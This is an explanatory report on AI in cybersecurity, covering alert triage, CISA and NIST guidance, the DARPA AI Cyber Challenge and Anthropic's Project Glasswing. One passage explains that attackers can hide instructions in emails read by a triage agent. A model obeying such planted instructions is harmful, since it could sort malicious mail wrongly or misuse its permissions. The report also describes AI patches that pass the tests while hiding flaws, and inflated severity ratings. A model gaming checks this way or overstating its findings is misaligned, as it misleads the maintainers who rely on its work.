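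The researchers then built a system with separate agents for planning, searching, challenging the proposed decision and judging the dispute. The system required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it to a person. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people.

That is a big improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so a filter that passed on every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. The agents did not know this, so their results are still informative. But the sample contained only five alerts from other stages of the attack, too few to show how well the new system detects an intruder who is already inside.

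### The CISA principles

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators of essential services to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and a way to keep operating without AI.

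Under the advice, predictive models, like the SWaT detectors, can work close to the equipment, while language models typically belong in the business network, where they can analyse data exported from the plant. The plant should send data out without giving the AI permanent access, so that someone who takes over the AI cannot use it to reach the pumps.

CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT, mainly because they can invent plausible but false information. Their output is also usually somewhat random, so the same readings can lead to different answers, and how they reach a decision is difficult to audit. Developers can remove most of the randomness, but the model can still give wrong answers.

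The best system that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed about one attack alert in 32. Under safety integrity level (SIL) 1, a model that makes one safety decision an hour may make at most one dangerous mistake in 100,000 decisions. The system's miss rate was more than a thousand times higher than that limit, although triaging alerts is a different task from making safety decisions.

CISA wants people to stay involved in critical decisions, and warns that if AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before people notice. The phishing trial suggests that human oversight is weakest when the AI reports that everything is fine. Training staff to check the AI against other sensors, as CISA advises, should help because it gives them evidence independent of the AI. A conventional device is even better. In the SWaT overflow attack, a float switch wired directly to the inlet valve could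 have stopped the water regardless of the data sent over the network.

The advice also includes comparing false alarms with the number of real events, a comparison that F1 scores on SWaT obscure. Following the advice is voluntary, and operators do not have to report whether they do. Some operators may depart from it unintentionally, because equipment makers increasingly build AI into their devices, and some of these devices need an internet connection. CISA therefore recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and let operators switch them off.

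The university's assistant follows several of the same ideas, although it does not protect physical equipment. It runs on the university's own computers, can read records but not change them, and leaves every decision to an analyst. It was evidently useful despite these restrictions.

### The NIST profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is writing broader guidance for organisations of all kinds, and published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) divides the subject into three areas, illustrated here with examples from security work.

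| Area | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protect AI systems | Stop an attacker from altering a detector's training data |
| Defend | Use AI for cyber defence | Sort reported emails with an agent |
| Thwart | Resist attacks that use AI | Prepare staff for convincing phishing emails written by AI |

The public could comment until 30 January 2026, and NIST lists the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments".

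The distinction is useful because a company may buy an AI tool for defence and forget that the tool needs protection too. An agent that sorts phishing emails reads text written by attackers, who can hide instructions in it. A successful attack may get one malicious email through if the agent can only read and sort, but it could do much more damage if the agent can also change passwords or disable accounts.

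## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

Defenders can also use AI before an attack to find and repair vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use. From 2023 to 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which AI systems had to do both without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, so they knew most of the flaws in advance. In the final, seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. But later audits found that many AI-written patches stop a crash without properly repairing the flaw, and the systems proved hard to use for people outside the teams that built them.

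### The contest and its scoring

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the contest in *SoK*. They include organisers and members of the winning team, so they had access to the contest's logs but are not independent.

Seven of 42 teams reached the final, and DARPA (2024) awarded each of them $2 million. The scored round began in June 2025 and lasted 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winner's patching software, explains that the teams could not touch their systems after deploying them.

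The 48 scored tasks came from 24 projects, including the network analyser Wireshark. In 16 tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in the code. In the other 32, the system received a recent change to the code and had to look for flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Forty of the planted flaws were in C code and 23 were in Java code. The organisers wrote most of them by hand so that language models could not reproduce them from their training data.

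DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the points.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that makes the program crash, as proof of the flaw | Up to 2 |
| A patch | Up to 6 |
| A verdict on whether somebody else's report of a flaw is right | Up to 1 |
| A bundle linking a proof, a patch or a report about the same flaw | Up to 7, or as many lost if a link is wrong |

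Proofs, patches and verdicts lost value steadily, down to half at the deadline. DARPA then multiplied the points for each task by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of accurate submissions. Suppose a system proves and patches a flaw halfway through the allotted time. It gets 1.5 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3 for linking them, or 9 in total. If half its submissions on that task were wrong, it keeps 94% of this, or 8.4 points. If three quarters were wrong, it keeps 68%, or 6.2 points. The formula therefore tolerated some mistakes but made mass guessing unattractive.

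A patched program had to build, pass the project's functional tests and not crash on any known input that triggered the flaw, including inputs from the organisers and rival teams. The rules banned patches that merely hid a flaw, and the organisers reviewed patches by hand.

### From a missing check to a crash

An invented photo program shows how the systems worked. Each photo file begins with a four-byte marker, followed by the caption's length and the caption. The program reserves 64 bytes of memory for the caption, then copies as many bytes as the file specifies without checking that they fit. A 100-byte caption overwrites 36 bytes of other data, which an attacker may be able to use to take control of the program.

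The system first builds the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks and stops the program when it misuses memory. Without one, a small overflow might cause no visible problem. The system also needs a harness, a short piece of code that feeds inputs to the part being tested. The contest supplied the harnesses.

The next technique, fuzzing, runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Random files would contain the right marker about once in 256⁴, or 4.3 billion, attempts, which would take about five days at 10,000 attempts a second. Modern fuzzers instead alter existing files and keep any that reach new parts of the program. If the program checks the marker one byte at a time, each correct byte reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps that file and builds on it. A fuzzer that always altered the right byte would need about 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. Real fuzzers need more, but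 far fewer than 4.3 billion.

Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can also point to the flaw, because the program copies data using a length taken from the file. Many such warnings are false, for example because another function has already checked the length. Five of the seven teams used language models and analysis tools to pick out the warnings most likely to be real. The models were only moderately reliable at judging finished reports. The organisers sent out 13 reports, five of them false. The two best-performing systems that relied on a model's assessment classified 10 and 9 of them correctly.

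Language models help most when a valid input is hard to guess. If each photo ends with a four-byte checksum calculated from the rest of the file, a partly correct checksum doesn't help a fuzzer find the right one. A model can read the code, work out the formula and write a short script that produces a valid photo with a 100-byte caption. Zhang and colleagues found that every team that used models to generate inputs had them write such scripts. In five systems, the fuzzer could also start from the model's attempts, including failed ones.

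When the sanitizer reports a crash, the system runs the file again to confirm the result. The file is then proof that anyone can check without trusting the AI.

### From a crash to a repair

A language model then receives the sanitizer's report, searches the code for the cause and proposes a patch. The system rebuilds the program, reruns it on the crashing file and usually runs the project's tests. If something fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. The winning system, Atlantis, had eight different patching agents and stopped when any of them produced a patch that passed.

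Suppose the tests for the photo program use captions of up to 40 bytes.

| Patch | 100-byte caption | Rival team's 5,000-byte caption | Functional tests | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject captions over 64 bytes | No crash | No crash | Pass | Yes |
| Reserve 128 bytes instead of 64 | No crash | Crash | Pass | No |
| Delete the caption feature | No crash | No crash | Fail | No |
| Reject captions over 50 bytes | No crash | No crash | Pass | No |

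The rival team's file shows that the second patch is faulty, and the functional tests show that the third is. The fourth passes every automatic check but rejects valid photos with captions of 51 to 64 bytes. Someone has to read the patch or write a better test to find this fault.

### Results of the final

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports a large gain over the semifinal of August 2024.

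| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |

DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70 and later corrected it to 63, so some accounts still give lower percentages. The gain over the semifinal does not measure progress in AI alone, because the final used different projects and admitted only the seven best teams. The final also dropped the semifinal's rule that a team had to prove a flaw itself before it could score for a patch.

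The percentages also combine all seven systems. Atlantis alone did less well. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, reports that the system found 43 planted flaws (68%) and got credit for patching 31 (49%).

| Team | Points for proofs | Points for patches | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 142.2 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 66.1 | 219.4 |
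| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 54.7 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 32.6 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 33.8 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 20.7 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 9.6 |

Much of the gap between teams came from breakdowns. One Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori scored little afterwards. Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proofs but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Theori would have come second without the 16.3 points it lost for inaccurate submissions. The ranking is therefore poor evidence of which method finds flaws best, though reliability matters to anyone who wants to leave such a system running.

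Teams submitted patches after 45 minutes on average, and DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task here means a successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which at $152 each gives about 2,360 successes. That is too many for seven teams working on 63 planted flaws and a few real ones, so the count probably includes many duplicates. One team, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw.

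The cost per repaired flaw is more informative. Trail of Bits (2025) reports spending $181 per point, or about $39,700 in total. Its system correctly linked a proof to a patch 19 times, at roughly $2,100 each. This is still cheap compared with expert labour, but it excludes two years of development. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported an automated run that validated and generated patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each.

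### How hard the test was

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without language models, on the same planted flaws to find out how much the AI had added. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks that supplied a recent code change, which a language model could read for clues. Others required input in complicated file formats or encoded text. The flaws that both approaches missed included two that required several steps of encryption or similar calculations, where a model's small errors add up.

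The comparison somewhat favours fuzzing, because the researchers ran it under ideal conditions on the harnesses that could reach the flaws. They still concluded that a system combining plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have placed in the top three if it had run reliably. This is a good reason not to credit language models with the whole 86%.

The organisers planted known flaws, so they could count what the systems missed. This is a great advantage over most evidence about AI in security. However, planted flaws may differ from those that programmers make by accident. The teams also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, along with 11 patches, and all 11 patches were for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, 12 of them patched. These flaws are better evidence that the systems work on ordinary mistakes, but nobody knows how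 many others like them the systems missed.

The organisers also supplied a working build and harnesses for every scored project, which many real projects lack. A flaw counted only if it could make a harness crash or trigger a similar alarm. A missing password check like the one in Australia's Medicare portal normally doesn't cause a crash, so the contest provides little evidence about finding such flaws.

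The contest also had no volunteer maintainers with a backlog of reports to review, which has become a serious burden for real projects. Finding a flaw in 45 minutes helps much less if maintainers can't review the patch for three months.

### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

The organisers reviewed patches by hand, which showed how often the automatic checks were misleading. Even for Atlantis and Buttercup (Trail of Bits' system), 16% and 21% of patches respectively were wrong. Shellphish had no wrong patches, probably because it filtered them strictly and submitted few. Its checks included fuzzing each patched program for five minutes.

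In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), members of Team Atlanta, the winning team, gave general-purpose coding agents a crashing input for each of the 63 planted flaws. They tested ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026 and read all 630 results by hand. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 flaws, up from 33 for an agent from 2025. But 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

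The most common mistake was changing the program's normal behaviour, as in the photo patch that rejects valid captions. The second most common was treating the symptom, for example by enlarging a block of memory when the real error was in calculating its size. In one Wireshark task, many agents relied on the length given in the packet, which an attacker can falsify. Having another model choose among patches from three agents usually helped, because a bad patch is easier to recognise next to a good one.

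Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) made the test harder in *PatchBench*. They chose 213 tasks based on real flaws in C and C++ code whose cause lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent could not simply add a check where the program crashed. They also moved the flaws into newer versions of the code and rewrote the surrounding lines, because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older benchmark were nearly identical to the developers' published ones, which suggests memorisation.

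A patch counted as correct only if it stopped many related crashes, passed the project's tests and, on harmless inputs, gave the same output as a hand-checked repair.

| System | Stopped the original crash | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best general-purpose agent | 97.2% | 59.2% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 48.4% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 42.7% |
| RoboDuck, Theori's system | 46.5% | 29.6% |

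Across 11 systems, checking only whether a patch stopped the original crash made the success rate look 1.83 times as high as it was. In one task, Buttercup prevented an overflow by deleting a feature that extracted information about encrypted connections. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the best agent's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

These rates are lower than in the final partly because the tasks were deliberately difficult, so they can't be used to estimate how often a typical patch is wrong. They do show that stopping the crash is a poor standard for accepting a patch. A wrong patch may still block a known attack while somebody writes a better one, but it can also do harm if the maintainers close the report and stop looking. The fuller checks also miss some incomplete patches. Manual review found that about 7% of the Atlantis and Codex patches that passed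 them left part of the flaw in place.

Maintainers also lack the hand-checked repair that Shen and colleagues used for comparison. They can compare a patched program with the old one on harmless inputs, but the outputs should sometimes differ, because the flaw may have caused wrong output as well as crashes. Someone who knows what the program is supposed to do still has to judge whether each difference is correct.

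### The released systems

The finalists had to publish their systems, and DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes for putting the technology to use. But by March 2026 the released systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams", according to *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The teams had designed them for the contest's cloud environment, which no longer existed. One system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Four teams had since released local versions or instructions, but it was still hard to combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching agent.

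Chin and colleagues, most of them from the university that led the winning team, built a common framework to solve this. It runs on a single machine, limits what each system can spend and lets systems exchange crashing inputs and patches. It can work with more than 1,000 projects that already use OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. They moved Atlantis to the framework and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects, three of them high-severity. This shows the technology can work outside the contest, though it was still run by experts who knew the system well.

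Parts of the systems have also become outdated quickly. In the *PatchBench* tests, general-purpose agents outperformed Buttercup and RoboDuck when using the same language model. Atlantis still contains patching agents designed around weaker models, including one that is allowed to change only one function per patch. Such limits once kept weaker models from getting lost in a large program, but they now prevent stronger models from repairing flaws that span several functions. The fuzzers and test environments should stay useful for longer, since any patching agent needs a crashing input and a way to check its patches.

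## Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that finds software flaws and writes working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic wanted the organisations to repair their own products and widely used open-source software before attackers had a comparable tool. Unlike the DARPA contest, the project dealt with real flaws in software already in use. The large technology firms that took part have since more than doubled the number of flaws they disclose, apparently without becoming slower at fixing them. Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have struggled to keep up. By November, their maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

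### How access widened

The twelve launch partners included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and IBM joined in May. Mosk (2026) recounts in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a further $4 million for groups that work on open-source software security.

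In June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from industries such as power, water and health care. RTTNews names Samsung, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA among them. Demand was high, partly because the US Treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve had called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting about the risks. The Star's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that banks then pushed for access.

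In August, Anthropic gave more defenders access to the cyber abilities of Mythos 5, a newer model, and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers (ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026)). In October it expanded a programme in which vetted security teams can apply for one of three levels of access (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)). Two days later it launched OSS Scanner, a service that scans open-source projects whose maintainers ask for it.

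### From candidate to installed patch

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to make a fake bank website look genuine.

A candidate flaw usually goes to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers then write and release a patch, as wolfSSL's have done. But the patch protects a device only after the manufacturer has built the new version into its software and the owner has installed it.

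The table shows how many findings from Anthropic's open-source scans had reached each stage. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The November figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Stage | May, high or critical severity | May, all severities | 2 November, all severities |
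|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | – | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Reviewers confirmed a large share of the candidates they examined, but by November they had examined only 17% of all candidates. They started with those that looked most serious, so the rest may contain more errors. Reviewers confirmed a smaller share of the model's severity ratings. In May, they agreed that only 62.4% of the flaws the model had rated high or critical were in that range.

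The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day on average, while maintainers patched about three. At that rate of patching, clearing the backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the customary 90 days that maintainers get before details become public, some patches appear without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the 90 days had passed for the May reports. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by May, about 60% of those reports would still lack a patch, although some may have been duplicates.

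Checking is also a bottleneck. Anthropic writes that it has not yet reported many flaws it has confirmed, because it lacks the capacity. At some maintainers' request, it also sends them findings that no outside firm has checked. This speeds up reporting but leaves the checking to the maintainers.

### What the partners reported

The partners' numbers are much larger, with more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws found in the first month. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

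By October, Anthropic claimed at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from partners between April and July, plus 5,500 from its own open-source scans. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The Hacker News reports that the partner figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That extrapolation is doubtful, because partners who had found many vulnerabilities were probably more willing to answer.

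Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. There is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw, since they could help an attacker. But Anthropic could still publish how many flaws each consenting partner had verified and fixed, because those totals wouldn't help an attacker.

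### Mosk's comparison with firms that had no access

Outsiders can, however, count the flaws that companies disclose. Most get a public identifier, called a CVE, with a date and the name of the affected product. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, used these records from October 2025 to September 2026 to compare 13 firms that had access (the launch partners and IBM) against 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic does not let companies controlled from China or Russia use any of its models, so none of the Chinese firms could join later.

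The regression compares growth rates. Suppose firms with access go from 30 disclosures a month to 72, while firms without it go from 10 to 11. Disclosures have grown by a factor of 2.4 with access and 1.1 without it, so the method credits access with a factor of

2.4 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 2.2.

This removes permanent differences in size and anything that raised disclosures everywhere by the same proportion. The result is right only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the project.

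Mosk's estimate from the real data is also a factor of 2.2, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.3. That is about 36 extra disclosures per firm per month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Adding Russian firms did not change the estimate, but there were only nine, with ten disclosures in total, so the comparison is effectively with China.

| Type of flaw | Growth at firms with access, relative to Chinese firms |
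|---|---|
| All | 2.2 times |
| High impact | 2.5 times |
| Open to remote attack without an account | 2.1 times |
| Memory errors, which a crash can confirm | 1.9 times |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks | 2.1 times |

The last row is important because it covers flaws like the missing password check in Australia's Medicare portal, which the DARPA contest hardly tested.

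The firms did not become measurably slower at fixing flaws. Mosk looked at 658 flaws reported to software makers by the Zero Day Initiative, which passes on outside researchers' findings. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the firms with access. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass fixes on to users. But both measures include only flaws that companies had disclosed, and mostly those they had already fixed, so they would miss a long queue of unrepaired flaws. The 13 firms together disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, while the partners as a whole said they had found over 10,000 serious ones in the first month.

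### Outside researchers and attackers

Companies also pay independent researchers for the flaws they report. These researchers could not use Mythos, and those working on Glasswing firms' code now had to compete with it. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers. Compared with researchers who had not worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. The two groups were equally likely to remain active.

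The shift may have made other software safer, but it was small. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code, it meant finding about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch. Total external reports to these firms still roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had not been active in 2024.

Mosk found no sign that disclosing more flaws helped attackers, which was a risk because many users install patches late. The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited before disclosure or within the following month started at 1.4% and fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change.

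The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if they exploit as many flaws as before. Before the launch, the 13 firms disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If disclosures doubled to 760 and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would halve to 0.9%. Mosk accepts this explanation and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate change in either direction.

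The project may still prevent attacks later. Attackers had probably prepared many of their 2026 attacks before April, so the flaws that Glasswing firms have removed would matter more in 2027. Showing this would require a fall in the number of exploited flaws, not just in the share.

### Other explanations for the increase

Anthropic chose some of the largest American technology firms, which might have started finding more flaws anyway. Mosk found no significant divergence from the Chinese firms in the months before early access began. A test using a false start date one year earlier showed no effect, and allowing Glasswing firms their own long-term trend reduced the factor only from 2.2 to 2.0. These checks make a gradual drift unlikely, but they can't rule out other changes that happened at about the same time.

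One such change was the release of better public models. Anthropic released two in April and May, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. Chinese firms could not use any of them, so the estimate may partly measure access to American AI in general. A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms largely avoids this problem. It gives a factor of only 1.4, which could be due to chance according to Mosk's main method.

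The smaller factor is compatible with the larger one, because this comparison had to stop in May and some of the 26 firms may have joined after that. Growth relative to the Chinese firms was also modest in the first two months, with factors of about 1.3 and 1.7. But because of the early cutoff, the evidence for the large increase from June onwards comes mainly from the comparison with Chinese firms.

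The number of published flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm per month to 32, which is the strongest evidence that Mythos made a difference. But their finds account for only about a third of the total rise. Much of the rest came from outsiders without Mythos, some of whom may have been using the new public models.

China's disclosure rules are another possible weakness in the comparison, but only if China tightened them in spring 2026. Since 2021, the rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and barred researchers from publishing details before a fix exists. Tighter rules would probably have led Chinese firms to publish fewer flaws themselves and independent bodies to publish a larger share, but neither happened. The Chinese sample is still an odd match for Apple or Microsoft, because two router makers, Tenda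 and TOTOLINK, account for much of it.

Disclosures also don't show how many flaws remain. A product with 200 undiscovered flaws and one with 20,000 could both have 60 disclosed a month. The first would soon have few left if its developers added no new ones, while the second would hardly improve. Mosk doesn't observe whether users installed the fixes, either.

### The criticism from VulnCheck

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has tracked the project since April and thinks Anthropic has exaggerated its success. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject, but most of his numbers come from Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that only 217 of the 37,966 findings were marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger in November, 15 more than in September. Another 1,654 were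 duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

In the ledger, Anthropic publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and reveals the details later. Anyone can then check that the details match the fingerprint, which shows that Anthropic did not invent or change the finding afterwards. Withholding the details protects users while a flaw is unpatched, but it makes the list a poor record of repairs.

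In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared Garrity's figures with the dashboard and found that Garrity's 217 flaws are only some of the 629 that have been patched. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic reveals a finding only when its disclosure window closes, often weeks after the patch. The dashboard's total rose from 421 in September to 629 in November, an increase of 208 rather than 15. Garrity's claim that fixes have almost stopped is therefore wrong, although 629 is still a small number. Anthropic could prevent the confusion by immediately marking ledger entries as patched without naming the project.

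Garrity also suggests that the duplicates piled up because other people found the flaws while Anthropic had yet to report them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, and lists flaws that others had already reported as "withdrawn". Even so, Anthropic admits that it had sent many duplicates to maintainers, who then had to work out that two reports described the same bug.

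Anthropic said in October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In November, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings, the dashboard listed 3,225. If duplicates explain most of the difference, they made up about a third of the reports counted in October.

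Garrity's criticism of the severity ratings is stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Exaggerated ratings are harmful because overloaded maintainers rely on them to decide what to fix first.

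He has also traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic, two of which attackers have exploited, and he doubts that the findings are useful to attackers. Two exploited flaws are too few to support much of a conclusion. Attackers exploit about 1% of all published flaws within three months, so one would expect four or five among 442, and the difference could easily be chance. A flaw also counts as unexploited if developers fix it before attackers discover it, which is the project's aim.

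### The experience of curl

curl is a tool for transferring data that a huge number of other programs use. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called the launch of Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the model had found just one vulnerability in curl. The original report had listed five.

In November OSS Scanner sent curl 45 more reports, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts.

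| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Low-severity vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong; the suggested patch would have created a vulnerability | 1 |

Although 91% of the reports described a real problem, only 11% described a vulnerability. The 91% is close to the 94.2% that Anthropic reports for its reviewed findings, so a maintainer can be disappointed even when most findings are "valid". Anthropic's rate also includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code is normally unreachable.

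The result looks worse for the scanner because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, and others had already used AI tools to search its code thoroughly. The maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. The scanner did not overstate the severity much this time, since it rated 44 of the 45 as low.

Stenberg found that the reports were accurate overall but far too long, and that they labelled bugs as vulnerabilities too readily. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to write the fix. Users had never run into most of the bugs. curl's maintainers had asked for the scan, and he writes that they may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

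### Why the counts are so far apart

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 129,000 | Flaws that partners in a survey said they had verified |
| 37,966 | Candidates from Anthropic's open-source scans, most of them unchecked |
| 5,087 | Findings reported to open-source maintainers |
| 629 | Reported open-source flaws with a released patch |
| 442 | Published CVEs that Garrity traces to Anthropic |
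| 217 | Ledger entries with the status "fixed" |

These figures are consistent because the large ones count discoveries and the small ones count repairs or public records of them. The organisations also differ in how easily they can repair flaws. A partner company searches code written by its own paid engineers, who can repair a flaw without contacting anyone else. An open-source maintainer gets a report from a stranger, often has another job, and must decide whether the report is worth spending an evening on. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's own code, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model than Mythos.

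Careful checking also seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small service that checks each finding and includes evidence that a maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He reported these figures himself, and a small service can choose responsive projects. But the gap between 80% and Anthropic's 12% is large enough to suggest that fewer, better reports would get more flaws fixed per hour of maintainers' time.

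### Flaws in embedded devices

Patching is hardest in embedded devices, the small computers inside medical equipment, building controls and industrial machines. On 12 November 2026 the security company Forescout reported that an AI system had helped its researchers find 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours. The researchers searched ten widely used TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets a device communicate over a network. Forescout estimated that the work would have taken nine months without AI (Geller, 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*).

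At 160 working hours a month, nine months is 1,440 hours, so the AI made the search about 16 times faster. The nine-month figure is the company's own estimate, and people may have needed more time to check and report the flaws. But even if the true speed-up was much smaller, finding roughly one flaw an hour in such widely used software is alarming.

Repairs can't speed up in the same way. The developer of the stack has to release a patch, each manufacturer has to test it in its own products, and each operator has to install it. A factory or waterworks may have to wait for a planned shutdown. Some manufacturers have gone out of business or stopped supporting the affected devices. Operators of those devices will get no patch and have to isolate or replace them.

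### Faster attacks and temporary shields

Attackers can use the same kind of AI to search for flaws, and AI agents have already broken into real systems, including the Medicare portal. Attackers also react quickly to published flaws, with or without AI. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a large batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free software for medical records. It also set up decoy servers, where attackers started exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over 23 days (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*).

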